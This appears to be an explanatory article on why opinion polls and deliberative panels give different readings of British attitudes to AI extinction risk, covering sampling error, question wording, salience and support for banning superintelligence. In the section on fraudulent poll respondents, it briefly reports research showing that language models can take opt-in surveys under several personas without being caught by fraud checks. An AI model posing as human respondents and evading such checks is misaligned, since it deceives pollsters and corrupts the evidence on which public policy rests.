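# Why deliberative panels and opinion polls give different readings of British attitudes to AI risk

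## How polls and deliberative panels work, and where they disagree

Researchers mostly study British attitudes to AI in one of two ways. They survey a thousand or more people and report percentages, or they bring a small group together for several days to hear from experts and discuss the subject, then publish the group's recommendations. The two methods have produced rather different pictures of what worries people about AI.

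In December 2025, 75% of UK adults told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. In the summer of 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, estimated from the answers that 9% of British adults would mention AI. In the autumn of 2023, 11 members of the public spent a week considering AI around the government's AI Safety Summit and made seven recommendations, mostly about governance and a bigger role for citizens. Davies lists all seven in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, and none is about extinction or a ban.

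These results don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can worry about AI and still name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic when given three blank lines to fill. A global governing body for AI, which heads the panel's list, would suit someone who fears extinction about as well as someone who fears for their job. But the three results seem to point towards different laws, which makes it hard to tell from them what the public wants the government to regulate.

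One such law is already before Parliament. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks. The bill defines it by the damage it could do to national security by displacing or getting round human authorities, Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. The bill would ban such systems, with fines and prison sentences for breaches, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Its long title covers their development, deployment and operation, according to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

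The bill will probably not pass. Private members' bills rarely do, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel nonetheless counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. If the 75% reflects a firm public wish for protection from catastrophic risk (very large harm from advanced AI, up to extinction), those parliamentarians can fairly claim to speak for a majority, at least about the problem. But the figure may mostly reflect how people answer when a pollster raises the subject, while their own priorities are everyday harms such as job loss, fraud and misuse of data. In that case, a government that declined the ban and legislated on those everyday harms would be closer to public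 opinion.

### How a poll gets its percentages

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which any adult can join. It recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites. They give their age, education and other details when they sign up, and earn points worth a small amount of money for each survey. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company chooses which members can take each survey, so that together they resemble the adult population. The British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling* treats this selection as the most important point, because a poll whose organisers choose the respondents is likely to be more reliable than one anybody can answer, such as a vote on a newspaper's website.

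Quotas help make the sample resemble the country. YouGov sets them for its weekly voting polls by age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, socio-economic grade and past vote. Weighting then adjusts for the imbalances that remain. Suppose women over 65 make up 12% of adults but only 10% of respondents. The pollster counts each of them as 1.2 people, and counts members of overrepresented groups as slightly less than one. YouGov weighted the December 2025 poll by age, gender, education, region and social grade. Elsey and Moss drew their sample from Prolific, another opt-in platform, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and their weights also accounted for how people voted in 2024.

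Weighting can correct the number of pensioners in a sample, but if pensioners who like answering online surveys think differently about AI from those who don't, the percentages will still be off. YouGov responds that internet use has spread so widely that the views of people online are now mostly indistinguishable from everyone else's.

A probability panel reduces self-selection by recruiting people at random, so nobody can volunteer for it. The research institute NatCen recruits its panel from studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, which starts from randomly chosen postal addresses. It reaches people by phone as well as online, because about a tenth of the public is not online, and it keeps trying for a month, whereas an online poll may close within a day. For *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, NatCen invited 5,650 panel members to take a survey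 in late 2024, and 3,513 of them finished it, 222 by phone. That is a response rate of 62%, but only among people who had already joined the panel. Anyone who had turned down the original survey was never invited, so some self-selection remains.

Pollsters disagree about how much it matters whether a sample is random or filled by quota. NatCen, which sells access to its panel, cites a 2020 academic review that found random samples generally more accurate. The British Polling Council, whose members mostly poll online, says the record shows that quota samples can be just as reliable.

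### How a deliberative panel reaches its recommendations

A deliberative panel is a small group of the public that hears evidence, discusses it and reports its views. In the fullest version, the organisers choose members by sortition, a lottery balanced for traits such as age and ethnicity. *How do I setup a citizens' assembly?*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that runs many of these events, describes a process in which the organisers send 5,000 to 10,000 letters to random postcodes. Interested recipients register and give some details about themselves, and the organisers draw members at random from that pool to match the population. Members are partly self-selected here too, since recipients can ignore the letter, but a daily payment of £50 or more makes it easier for people with no special interest to say yes.

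Members then go through three stages. First, they learn by hearing and questioning witnesses with a range of views. Next, they deliberate, usually at small tables with a trained facilitator who keeps the loudest person from taking over. Finally, they agree on recommendations, often by a vote. Involve sets a minimum of 30 hours, and its indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people is between £66,000 and £107,500. Elsey and Moss, by comparison, offered each respondent 30p for a task they expected to take two minutes.

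Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies follow the same three stages but differ in scale. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė used cases up to 2020 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that assemblies averaged 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings, while juries averaged 34 people and 4.1 days. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* gives a smaller size for juries, of 12 to 25 people. British organisers use the word "assembly" loosely. Česnulaitytė reclassified three British "assemblies" as juries, and suspects that the label "jury" had gone out of favour after a run of poorly regarded juries in the 1990s and 2000s. An event with 40 members and four days of meetings meets Involve's standard for an assembly, but is much closer to the OECD average for a jury.

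A public dialogue usually produces an account of people's hopes and worries, with the reasons behind them, whereas a jury is expected to reach a verdict. Sciencewise, the government-backed programme for public dialogues, defines them as a process in which members of the public deliberate with scientists, stakeholders and policy makers on issues relevant to future policy. The specialists join the discussion rather than just giving evidence and leaving. According to Involve's *Public Dialogue*, a dialogue runs over at least two days, and British organisers use the method mainly for science and technology.

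A stakeholder assembly deliberately includes people with a professional connection to the issue, whom Involve excludes from citizens' assemblies, though the two kinds of event can look similar. The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held in spring 2026, had 99 participants at 13 discussion tables and produced 16 recommendations. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the event lasted a day and its participants came from government, the NHS, finance, academia and civic society as well as the wider public. The university's *Governing the Future* (2026) presents the recommendations as the university's own, "shaped by" the discussions. They are evidence of what informed and interested people think, but weak evidence of what the public thinks. Participants also asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

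### How much of the gap could be sampling error

Suppose for a moment that both surveys had picked their respondents purely at random. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is then

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people who gave the answer, written as a proportion, and n is the number who took part. YouGov put its question to 1,287 people. With p at 0.75, p(1 − p) comes to 0.1875. Divide that by 1,287, take the square root, and the result is about 0.0121; multiply by 1.96 and the margin is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points either way. For Elsey and Moss's 9% of 1,452 people the same steps give about 1.5 points. Chance would therefore put one figure between roughly 73% and 77% and the other between 7.5% and 10.5%. The margin on the difference between them is about 2.8 points, and the difference is 66.

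Neither sample was random, so the true uncertainty is larger. Weighting alone increases it, because a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. Elsey and Moss correct for this in their own intervals. The bigger worry is error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Elsey and Moss point out that volunteers may differ from the public in ways no weighting variable captures, and YouGov acknowledges that its margin of error leaves out the effects of question wording and of people answering to make themselves look good.

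Some poll respondents are not genuine. A YouGov survey for the Bible Society in 2024 put monthly church attendance at 12%, up from 8% in 2018, and prompted many stories about a religious revival. Random-sample surveys showed no such rise. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* reports that the share of churchgoing Christians in the British Social Attitudes survey fell from 12% to 9% over the same years. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) found no revival in the following year's data either. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov accepted that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points, and it now says that under 1% of its UK panellists fail its checks. Pew also cites work by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed that language models can take opt-in surveys under several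 personas without being caught by fraud checks.

An error of a few points was enough to make a decline in churchgoing look like a revival. It could matter for the 9% as well, since three points would be a third of that figure, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 9% and 75%. Pollsters' record on voting suggests errors of a similar size. The British Polling Council requires members to state, when they publish voting intentions, that there is a 9 in 10 chance that the true figure lies within 4 points of theirs. Polls about AI can't be checked against election results as voting polls can, so their error may well be larger, but it would have to be ten or more times larger to account for the gap. Both surveys also used opt-in samples, and a bias common to volunteers would more likely shift both figures in the same direction.

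Even if a lottery had chosen the panel's 11 members, the margin of error around an even split would be about 30 percentage points. A group that size can show what reasons people find persuasive and what they can agree on, but it can't measure how many people in the country hold a view.

### Four differences that could explain it

The remaining explanation is the design of the research. The three results differ in how the organisers worded the question, whether they named the risk, what agenda they set, and how much time and information people had.

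The British Polling Council warns that two polls on abortion, taken at the same time and in similar ways, can give very different results because they portray abortion differently. YouGov's question about AI set a low bar, since a person need only think a threat possible and unwelcome to be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could eventually" pose one. Rethink Priorities asked for the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years, which required people to compare causes over a fixed period. If wording accounts for much of the gap, the percentages should move when a pollster changes only the wording.

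Even a neutrally worded question puts an idea in front of people when it names a risk. YouGov's prompted question names the threat and offers fixed answers, so it measures stated concern. An open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, comes closer to measuring salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted. Election polls face the same problem. YouGov says that adding a small party to the list it reads out "can artificially boost support", while leaving out a party with a real following can hide that support. By the same reasoning, the 75% figure may overstate how much AI is on people's minds, and the 9% figure may understate how many would take the risk seriously.

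The agenda, which researchers define as the question, materials and speakers that organisers put before people, can also affect the results of both methods. The British Polling Council notes that a pressure group may commission a poll on a single aspect of an issue and get a partial picture even from fair questions. A panel that spends its days on jobs and elections will tend to write recommendations about those subjects. If it doesn't mention superintelligence, that may only be because the subject hardly came up. Involve tries to limit this problem by having an independent advisory group review the programme. But it also says that an assembly should take only questions within the powers of the body that commissions it. A council or a hospital trust cannot ban superintelligence, so a panel working for one would have little reason to discuss a ban.

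Deliberative panels are designed to give people time and information. Their organisers want the view people hold after they have learned about a subject and argued over it. Healthcare Improvement Scotland openly states the underlying assumption that a group which has weighed the evidence will reach conclusions representative of the wider public. A sceptic can reply that thirty hours of hearing and debating evidence make the members unlike the public they came from. Both could be right, because what people think now is a separate question from what they would think after a week's study. A deliberative poll can measure the change directly, because its organisers survey the participants and report how their opinions shifted. In Česnulaitytė's data, these polls average 226 people and last about a day and a half. Comparing YouGov's 75% with the People's Panel's seven recommendations can't measure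 that change, because all four things differ at once.

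## How question wording changes answers about extinction and bans

Between 2023 and 2025, pollsters used at least four questions to ask British adults about the danger AI poses to humanity, and the share who sounded worried ranged from 17% to 75%. YouGov asked three of them, one about concern in December 2025 and two in a survey on threats to human survival (YouGov, 2023). Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked the fourth for the research company Public First in *What does the public think about AI?*

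| Poll | Subject of the question | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | Concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | Levels of concern, from "very" to "not at all" | 29% very, 45% somewhat, 20% not very or not at all |
| YouGov, 2023 | The most likely causes of human extinction | Up to three from a list | 17% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, 2023 | Whether the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI | As many threats as people liked | 64% said it should |
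| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | The chance that a superintelligence causes human extinction in the next 100 years | A probability | 24% put it above 10% |

The two questions from 2023 are the best to compare because they come from the same survey, so neither the sample nor the date can explain why one gave 17% for AI and the other 64%. The question that gave 17% had a limit of three choices, as Elsey and Moss's did. That limit probably explains much of the gap, since 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 29% pandemics. On the other question, people could ask for as many contingency plans as they liked, and 88% wanted them for nuclear threats, 87% for pandemics and 62% for meteorites. People can want a plan for an event they think very unlikely, so the 64% for AI, the same share as for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, is weak evidence that they see AI as one of the greatest dangers.

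Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the pollster keeps the question the same. In 2016, 5% of Britons put AI among their three causes of extinction, and 7% did in February 2022, before the share jumped to 17%. Support for contingency plans rose from 27% to 44% to 64% over the same period. YouGov links the change to ChatGPT and to a public statement in which leading figures in AI ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the share of people who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. People seem to have added AI to their fears without becoming more pessimistic overall.

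Timing may partly explain some of these rises. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, came out in a week of warnings about the technology, much as the 2023 survey had. But the rises aren't all a passing reaction to the news. In the United States, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Question wording is unlikely to explain a rise in only one of the two groups.

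### What people mean by "concerned"

A single poll question about concern can't separate how likely people think an outcome is from how bad they think it would be. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will wipe out humanity can honestly tell a pollster that they are "very concerned". So can someone who puts the chance at one in a million but thinks it would be the worst thing that could ever happen.

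This ambiguity matters more for extinction than for most subjects, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. People who take the question to be about how bad it would be will push the figure up, however unlikely they think it is. People also try to work out what a pollster wants to know, and some may feel that "not at all concerned" is a strange thing to say about the fate of humanity.

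In Britain, people's concern about an AI risk can differ from how likely they think it is. *UK Compass*, a study by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used a YouGov survey from November and December 2025 to ask about both. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on concern and likelihood. Risks involving biological and nuclear weapons scored high on concern but lower on likelihood. If extinction follows the same pattern, many of the 75% may dread it without much expecting it.

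A pollster can avoid the problem by not asking about concern. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026) asks only whether such an outcome is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That is a better question about belief, but respondents must still decide what counts as realistic. One person might consider a 1% chance of everyone dying realistic, while another might consider it far-fetched.

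The phrase "threat to humanity" in the December 2025 poll is also vague. It could mean extinction, but someone worried about mass unemployment or the collapse of trust in what they see online could reasonably say yes.

### How YouGov redesigned its American question

In April 2023 YouGov had an unusual chance to find out how much its questionnaire affected the answers. It had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press objected because respondents had read about a proposed pause in AI development and fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question, and because the question seemed to assume that AI could end humanity.

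YouGov then ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, and dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence. It first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. It then listed AI as one of nine possible causes and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. The 10% who said so did not get the question about concern.

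The result was almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This is fairly good evidence that the alarming lead-in hadn't caused the 46%, but it isn't conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the passage about profound risks might have lowered concern, while opening the survey with the end of humanity might have raised it. Both polls also asked about concern, so comparing them can't show what people meant by the word.

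The new poll allowed a partial check on that, because it also asked how likely each cause was. The two figures were close for AI, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% at least somewhat concerned. They were 20 points apart for an act of God, which 62% called likely and 42% were concerned about. So the ambiguity may have had little effect on the American figure for AI, although similar totals don't prove that the same people gave both answers.

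Before naming any cause, YouGov asked in the same poll how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. The general figure should have been at least as high as either of these, since anyone who fears extinction by a particular cause must also fear extinction. YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than the general one that includes it.

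Responses to the other causes on the list give some idea of how much concern this kind of question can prompt. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and 37% about an asteroid. AI ranked well above aliens but fifth overall, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The 75% can't be compared with other threats in this way, because the December 2025 article reports no equivalent figures for them.

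### Percentages and odds

Asking people for a probability separates how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be, but their answers are even more sensitive to the form of the question.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for probabilities in the usual way, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first showed them ten examples of probabilities, many of them very low, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

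Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to numbers already in view. People asked for a percentage are inclined to choose a number between 1 and 99, and 1% feels like a small chance. The examples of lightning and presidents make one in a million feel like a normal answer. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect. It also can't show that the lower figure is closer to what people believe, since the examples could have lowered their answers just as the percentages had raised them.

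Most people probably have no settled estimate for a poll to measure. That weakens the finding by Dupont and colleagues that 24% of UK adults put the risk from superintelligence above 10%. The share would quite possibly have been much smaller if they had asked for odds after a list of rare events. Their comparison between threats should be more reliable, because people rated each threat on the same scale. The share who put the risk above 10% was about ten percentage points higher for climate change than for superintelligence, and about ten points lower for an asteroid.

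People who can't say whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 30 million may still be worried about it and have firm views on whether companies should take it. This is partly why campaigners prefer to poll on policy.

### Support for banning superintelligence

ControlAI has published two YouGov polls on what the government should do about AI. One of them, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), surveyed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. The most popular proposal, at 87%, would make developers prove their systems are safe before release. Mandatory testing by the government's AI Safety Institute got 82%, monitoring of large computing clusters 76%, and a ban on AI that can escape from the environment it runs in 75%. Support was lower for banning AI that can improve itself (63%) and lowest for banning AI smarter than humans (60%).

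ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) also reported 60% support for public policy to prevent AI from gaining superhuman abilities, and the same for an international treaty to ban such systems. But 74% agreed that policy should aim to stop AI from gaining those abilities *rapidly*. The 2025 poll has a similar gap, with 73% in favour of halting the quick development of superintelligence. In both years, slowing development drew 13 or 14 points more support than an outright ban. Roughly one adult in seven seems to want superintelligence to come more slowly without wanting to rule it out.

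Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, says the public is "very clear about what they want", which is for Labour to keep its promise of new AI laws (Perrigo, 2025, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*). He wants rules that apply only to the most powerful models, and says nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". That condition makes his position as close to the proposal that got 87% as to the one that got 60%.

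Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, may affect these polls, and it is probably strongest on subjects people know little about. In the 2023 poll, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, while 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. ControlAI considered it significant that so few people chose "don't know" on such a technical question. But in a survey by Dupont and colleagues the following year, only 31% of UK adults said they could confidently explain how modern AI models work. Many of the 74% were probably endorsing the sensible general idea of monitoring AI companies, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about training runs.

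Agreement bias tends to raise support for every proposal, so it may have inflated all the 2025 figures, but it doesn't easily explain why they ranged from 60% to 87%. *UK Compass* avoided this bias by asking people which of two opposing statements was closer to their own view. In one pair, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% would trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. The format didn't automatically favour caution, since people split 48% to 41% on whether to keep anonymised NHS data from private companies. Support for oversight is therefore strong even without agreement bias. None of the six pairs offered a ban on superintelligence, so it's unclear how far the 60% support for one would fall in this format.

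The nearest test comes from the United States, where YouGov's redesigned poll of April 2023 randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. When the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause, the split was 61% to 19%. When it also included critics' claims that the leaders had overstated the risks and that a pause would threaten "enormous social and economic benefits", the split was 60% to 20%. Only about 330 people saw each version, giving a margin of error of roughly five points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but a large one is unlikely. The version that mentioned only the leaders' position had drawn 69% support in YouGov's original poll, soon after they published their letter, so the timing or the surrounding questions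 apparently mattered more than the counterarguments.

### What happens when a policy has a price

A six-month pause has smaller drawbacks than a permanent ban. ControlAI's summaries mention no drawbacks to any of the proposals, such as slower growth or a lead for other countries. Dupont and colleagues did mention one when they asked people to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant letting countries like China take the lead. The public split almost evenly, with 39% for the frontier and 43% for responsible development.

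They also asked about a ban, and the result seems to contradict ControlAI's, but the question covered a broader ban and offered different answers. Only 17% wanted to ban new research into AI now, and 40% called it a bad idea. It was the only policy on the list that more people rejected than wanted immediately. A ban on AI research would cover much that ControlAI doesn't want to stop, including the specialised systems for science and medicine that its own campaign statement praises. People could also say that a policy wasn't necessary now but might be later, and about half the public was open to a research ban at some point. Some of those people would presumably have counted as supporters if the only choices had been support and opposition.

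People do not always reject a policy when told its drawbacks. *UK Compass* asked people to choose between paired statements. In one pair, 70% backed the right of writers and artists to refuse the use of their work in training AI, while 17% put the UK's competitiveness first. In another, 69% chose the statement about the danger of depending on American technology over the one about having access to the best of it. People seem willing to give up some competitiveness for a concrete protection. The even split over China may reflect a more frightening drawback, or a vaguer benefit, since "responsible development" could mean almost anything. None of these British polls did all three things needed for a fair test of the 60%: naming superintelligence, saying what the country might lose by banning it, and offering strict licensing as an alternative.

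### Whether repeated majorities answer the objections

ControlAI's main reply to such doubts is that the majorities keep recurring, across parties and proposals. In 2023 every proposal it polled had more support than opposition, and the treaty had majority support among voters of every party. Fifteen months later, 60% again supported a ban. This consistency shows that the answers aren't random, but ControlAI commissioned both polls from the same pollster to test policies it was campaigning for. If the wording in 2023 encouraged people to say yes, similar wording in 2025 would have done the same and produced about the same figure.

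Polls commissioned by other clients are more useful for this purpose. The survey by Dupont and colleagues is hard to dismiss as campaigning for a ban, because its foreword, by an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, looks forward to "widespread AI deployment". Yet only 21% of UK adults in the survey thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. *UK Compass* is less independent than it might seem, because it ends with advice for people campaigning for regulation, but it used a different format and also found a large majority for stronger rules. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, but they find general public support for careful management and regulation of AI across the surveys they cover. They also say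 there are too few good tracking studies and too few questions that researchers have tested to check what they measure.

The polling therefore supports Miotti's claim that people want binding rules, but it would give weaker support to a claim about the details of those rules. In January 2025, 74% supported giving the AI Safety Institute the powers of a regulator. That winter, the *UK Compass* survey found that 54% of the public had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of the institute, which the government had by then renamed the AI Security Institute. Many of the 74% must have supported the idea of a regulator without having a view of this institute.

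## Stated concern compared with what people raise unprompted

A poll that names one danger at a time can't show which danger people would put first. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity. The research company Verian asked about more ordinary problems that same month. Its *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) reports that 75% of British adults were very or fairly concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, and 72% about AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions. Four in ten were very concerned about irresponsible use, compared with 29% for the threat to humanity. That may mean everyday harms trouble people more, but the two companies used different samples and slightly different answer scales.

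Researchers measure salience, or how readily people raise an issue unprompted, in three main ways. They can ask what people first think of when they hear about AI (first association), ask about a wider subject such as human extinction and count how many people bring up AI (unprompted mention), or ask about the country's problems in general and see where AI ranks (rank). People could give different alternative answers to each question, so there is no reason to expect the figures to match.

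### First thoughts about AI

In autumn 2023, 18% of Britons said AI made them think first of the risk to humanity's survival, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. Half thought first of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society. YouGov published the figures in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit, when the news was full of warnings about extinction, but they had barely changed since May.

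People's first thoughts can leave out other concerns, since someone who thinks first of their job may think of extinction a moment later. The 50% is also not purely a measure of worry, because it presumably includes some people who expect AI to make everyday life better. There can't have been many of them, though, since only 16% of Britons were optimistic about AI's impact overall.

YouGov doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. *UK Compass* more recently asked people to describe AI in their own words, and they described it in terms of "brains, machines, monsters, and fakes". A monster could stand for extinction or for general unease, so these answers don't show whether the 18% has grown.

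### Causes of extinction in people's own words

When Elsey and Moss asked people for three likely causes of human extinction, 9% included AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%). Far more included climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%).

In YouGov's poll the year before, 17% of people chose AI from a list of risks, but only 9% named it when Elsey and Moss asked without a list. Several other risks did better without a list. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, and pandemics from 29% to 37%. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. The extra answers alone could have raised AI to about 25%. The comparison is rough, because the pollster and the year changed along with the format.

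Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. In that case, some of the 17% who chose AI from the list did so partly because the list suggested it. Or people may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and a list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer. The 9% who named AI unprompted would then undercount the people who already held that view.

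Respondents could name only three risks, so whether they mentioned AI also depended on what else they named. Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to mention AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised it as a concern. They cautiously suggest that these voters had room to name AI because they were much less likely to name climate change.

The British figure dates from summer 2024 and may now be too low. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans a very similar question four times. The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, chance could easily account for the rise from 12% to 15%, but probably not for the rise from 15% to 24%. The Observatory considers the method rough because some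 participants clearly don't take the questions seriously, and it trusts the trend more than the 24% figure.

### AI among the country's problems

Few people worry about extinction of any kind when they think about the state of the country. For its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), Ipsos asked 995 adults to name the most important issue facing Britain and then any others, without giving them a list. Only 3% mentioned AI or technology, and five people put it first. By comparison, 42% mentioned immigration and 32% the economy. The AI category covers every kind of worry about technology, so the share with catastrophic risk in mind was probably smaller. However, 11% named unemployment, and some of them may have been thinking of AI.

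A risk can rank low and still concern people. In the same survey, 1% named nuclear weapons or nuclear war, and nobody named pandemics. Yet when YouGov asked in 2023 which threats the government should prepare for, almost nine in ten people chose each of these. People seem content to leave some dangers to the government until they become pressing.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a larger survey, whose 3,510 respondents in June 2026 came from earlier official surveys. Respondents could select as many issues as they liked, and ONS (2026) found that 88% selected the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 59% immigration. Neither the June bulletin nor the November one includes AI among the issues it reports, or makes clear whether AI was an option.

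That omission matters because far more people select an issue when prompted than name it unprompted. Only 20% named the NHS when Ipsos asked in August, about a quarter of the share who had selected it in the ONS survey two months earlier. Immigration fell much less, from 59% to 42%. A wide gap between prompted and unprompted answers is therefore normal, even for a service that almost everyone uses. AI's gap is still exceptional. Its drop from 75% to 3% is much steeper than the NHS's, although it compares concern with importance.

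ONS also asked in June how AI could harm people's own lives. The most common answers were difficulty telling whether news or information is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime (63%). Almost half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. These figures are good evidence that everyday harms worry people, but they don't show that people worry more about those harms than about extinction, because none of the impacts ONS reports is catastrophic. Before answering, respondents had also read a definition of AI whose examples included Alexa, music recommendations and facial recognition for unlocking phones, which probably didn't bring extinction to mind.

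### Conversations with an AI interviewer

Catastrophic risk came up much more often when people could talk at length. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview 1,263 UK adults. The system asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and suggested they think about their experiences, hopes and concerns. It then chose follow-up questions based on their answers, with a maximum of 12 questions.

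YouGov sorted the conversations into 14 themes. Productivity came up most, in 53% of interviews. Misuse and online harms came up in 32%, jobs and the economy in 31%, and safety and catastrophic risk in 26%, well ahead of privacy (18%) and the environment (15%). On this evidence, people who talk about AI for a while mention safety and catastrophic risk almost as often as jobs and the economy. Part of the reason must be that they could mention as many themes as they liked, unlike people given three blanks to fill.

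The 26% covers more than fear of extinction. YouGov's category includes loss of human control and risks to humanity's existence, but also weapons and military use, so a person worried about armed drones would count. The themes also overlap. One man whom YouGov quotes under misuse described criminals imitating a child's voice to frighten a parent, then added that he was worried about "the potential loss of control".

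YouGov counted 1,964 mentions of the catastrophic theme, about six for each person who raised it, and concluded that these people spent half or more of their interviews on it. This may overstate their interest, because one answer can contain several mentions, and an interviewer that follows up on answers tends to keep people on a subject they have raised.

YouGov says the participants in this exercise were not nationally representative, because they were panel members who had opted in to chatting with an AI interviewer. They probably included few people who avoid AI, although 37% of UK adults told YouGov in December 2025 that they never use it. The percentages therefore describe the interviewees, not the public as a representative poll would. Each participant also talked to the interviewer privately, whereas members of a deliberative panel discuss the issues with each other.

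The opening question also affects what people raise in such conversations. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, the AI interviewer began by asking what impact people expected over the next ten years, straight after a question about taxing work done by AI. Employment was a major theme, followed by misinformation, fraud and trust. Some people mentioned military uses, but YouGov reported no theme of catastrophic risk. An invitation to address the heads of AI companies may simply prompt more talk of catastrophe than a question about tax does.

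### Whether low salience means low priority

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) urge policymakers to work on risks "already of clear public concern" rather than speculate about future ones. When they asked AI researchers around the world in 2024 what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Since these people work on AI, unfamiliarity with the idea can hardly explain the low figure.

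Campaigners have found a similar pattern among the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the UK, and found that AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They then tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 people, all in the United States. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

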